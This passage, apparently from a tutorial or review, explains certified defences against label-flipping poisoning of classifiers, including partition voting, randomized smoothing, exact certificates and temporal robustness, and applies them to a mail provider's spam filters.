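| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 3 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 8 hours |

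The times are for one graphics processor and exclude feature learning, which the operator does once. Several processors could train the models in parallel.

On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than two points and raised the number of label flips that predictions could withstand about 16-fold. This result depended on good shared features. In the version for attackers who can also add or remove images, each model learned only from its own part of the training data. With 50 models, accuracy was 70.2%, and predictions for half of the test images could withstand nine additions or removals. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so fewer than half of the test images could be certified at all.

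The mail provider shouldn't learn shared features from its own mail, since outsiders write much of it. A language model trained elsewhere, without the provider's mail or labels, would be a safer source of these features.

Even with good features, filters may classify rare mail less accurately. If one sender's 400 messages are spread at random over 920 parts, about 595 of the filters are trained on none of them and have to classify that sender's mail by its resemblance to mail from others. The overall accuracy in a table like this one could hide such a loss.

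The number of models also limits how many flips a vote can survive. A unanimous vote among *k* models survives about *k*/2 flips, so 920 filters can never certify more than 460. To cover the 6,000 labels a week that the spammer with 300 accounts can supply, the provider would need at least 12,000 filters. Each would train on about eight messages and hardly learn anything.

It could do better by assigning user labels by account instead of by message. All of an account's labels would go to the same filter, so 300 accounts could change at most 300 votes, however often they clicked. A lead of 760 to 160 would then survive any labels from this spammer's accounts. This only works if a click adds a labelled copy of the message without removing an example from another part. Mail that nobody clicked on would also have to be grouped, for instance by sender, and the spammer's sending domains would then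 count towards the budget too.

### Certificates from random noise

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) certifies predictions by adding noise to the training labels. In effect, the method flips each label with probability *q*, trains a classifier, repeats this with new random flips, and uses the most common prediction. Levine and Feizi explain that the method doesn't require training all these classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear classifiers, for which they can calculate the result directly.

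The noise helps because a few deliberate flips are hard to distinguish from the random ones. A simple bound for two classes shows how much. Let *e* be the share of noisy classifiers that give the less common answer. One deliberate flip can multiply this share by at most (1 − *q*)/*q*, so *r* flips can't change the prediction as long as

*e* × ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^*r* < 0.5

If *e* is 0.1%, the guarantee covers 15 flips when *q* is 0.4 and 155 when *q* is 0.49. But more noise makes the labels less informative. By the earlier formula for random flips, the provider would need 25 times as many examples at *q* = 0.4 to learn as reliably as from correct labels, and 2,500 times as many at 0.49. In practice, *e* would therefore rise with *q*, and the guarantee would cover fewer flips than in this example.

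Levine and Feizi compare the noise and voting methods. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were still classified correctly after 175 label flips with noise and 392 with voting. The comparison seems reasonably fair, since both methods learned their features in the same way. On MNIST, the noise method withstood fewer than 200 flips and classified less than 60% of clean images correctly. With noise, however, the operator doesn't have to train and store a thousand models.

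Both methods did much better on the easier task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with 13,007 training images. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified some predictions against as many as 2,000 flips, although their best certified accuracy at that level was below 70%. A special form of voting certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 flips. A certificate measured on an easy task may therefore not carry over to a hard one.

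### Exact certificates

The formula for votes assumes that a single flip can change any model's vote. Many models can withstand more, so the true number of flips may be far higher than the certified one. An exact certificate gives the true number.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam et al., 2024) calculates the most damage that a limited number of flipped labels can do to a very wide neural network. A sufficiently wide network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like an SVM whose kernel can be calculated in advance. Finding the most damaging flips then becomes one optimisation problem with an exact answer. The method, LabelCert, can also certify a whole test set at once. This is useful because certifying each example separately allows for different flips each time, while a real attacker has to use one set of flips for all of them.

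LabelCert is too slow to handle more than a few hundred labelled examples, according to Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They found conditions under which the calculation is fast enough for standard image datasets, and then combined it with voting.

Suppose the mail provider trains ten filters, and seven vote "spam". If the provider only counts votes, it can guarantee that the decision survives two flips, since a third could leave only four filters voting "spam". Now suppose an exact calculation shows that changing any one of the seven votes takes at least 100 flips. The attacker still has to change three votes, so he needs at least 300 flips. If some filters are easier to change than others, the provider should add up the flips needed to change the three easiest.

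With more than two classes, the smallest set of flips that changes the prediction is harder to find, because a vote can move to any of several classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that a computer can still find it in a reasonable time. On CIFAR-10, their method with ten parts certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than the usual vote count did with 1,000 parts. An operator may therefore get a better guarantee from a few well-trained models than from many poor ones.

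However, the exact certificate applies only to networks of unlimited width, so it doesn't cover the provider's filter if that is an ordinary network. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use an existing method that limits how far training can move each parameter, and they describe its guarantees as overly loose.

### Spending the budget over many rounds

A certificate's limit applies to all the false labels in the training set, including those from earlier rounds. Suppose the provider keeps all its data, a spammer adds 20 flipped labels every week, and the decision on one message is certified against up to 160. If the honest votes don't change, he reaches that limit after eight weeks, and in the ninth the certificate no longer covers the decision. If he adds 20 flips in the first week, 40 in the second and so on, his total passes 160 in the fourth week.

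A provider that compared the 160 only with each week's new flips would always find a comfortable margin. It would be making the same mistake as a provider that compared each filter only with the previous week's.

A limited training window helps because old flips eventually drop out. With a four-week window and 20 flips a week, the training set never contains more than 80 flips. The provider can calculate the longest safe window by dividing the number of flips the certificate covers by the number it expects each week, which gives eight weeks here. It has to repeat the calculation after each retraining because the votes change.

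But self-training can keep an attack in the window. The 225 labels that the corrupted filter gave the spammer's mail in one week would alone exceed a budget of 160. The provider could leave such labels out of the certified filter's training data, or accept a label only if the earlier vote on that message would have survived more false labels than the provider expects. Either way, the filter would learn from fewer examples.

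### Counting weeks instead of labels

A guarantee that holds only up to a set number of false labels is of little use against an attacker who can easily add more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead measure an attack by time. Its earliness is how long ago the first poisoned example arrived, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. A temporally robust model keeps its prediction as long as the earliness or duration stays below a stated limit, regardless of how many examples the attacker poisons.

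A simple version for the mail provider would train a separate filter on each of the last 52 weeks. If 40 filters vote "spam" and 12 vote "legitimate", an attacker has to change more than 14 votes to reverse the decision, assuming again that a tie blocks the message. An attacker who can change labels in only 14 of the weeks therefore fails, even if he controls every label in them.

This guarantee works well with the tests for slow change. The cumulative sum in the earlier example raised its alarm in week 9, so the provider would have five more weeks to find and remove the false labels before this decision was at risk. Without such a test, a frog-boiling attacker could continue past week 14, when the guarantee would no longer cover the decision.

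The date each label arrived has to come from the provider's own records. If a user changes the label on an old message, the new label should count as arriving on the day of the change. Otherwise someone could alter labels from many past weeks in one afternoon. Labels copied from a corrupted filter are also a problem, because they extend the attack beyond the weeks when the attacker was active.

Separate weekly filters also adapt slowly. Only five of the 52 have been trained on a kind of spam that first appeared five weeks ago. A decision that 14 weeks of false labels can't change will also stay the same after 14 weeks of correct labels, and a certificate for 160 flips also rules out a change from 160 honest corrections. The provider might therefore certify only decisions that should rarely change, such as those on established senders, and use a filter that adapts faster for new spam.

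### Stable predictions can be wrong

A certificate guarantees that a given number of flips can't change a prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. A filter that blocks every message would have a perfect certificate, since no number of flips could change its decisions. If 620 filters wrongly label a bank's real notice "spam", the mistake survives 160 flips just as a correct decision would. Levine and Feizi count only correct predictions in their tests, which they can do because they know the true labels. The provider needs its trusted set to do the same, and should report the certified share separately for each slice.

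The guarantee also covers only attacks through the training data. A spammer can still rewrite his message until the filter delivers it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting protects against some backdoors but not others. It protects against a backdoor if the trigger works only because the attacker poisoned the training data. If the trigger phrase would also fool a filter trained on clean data, the message will get through even if the votes are stable.
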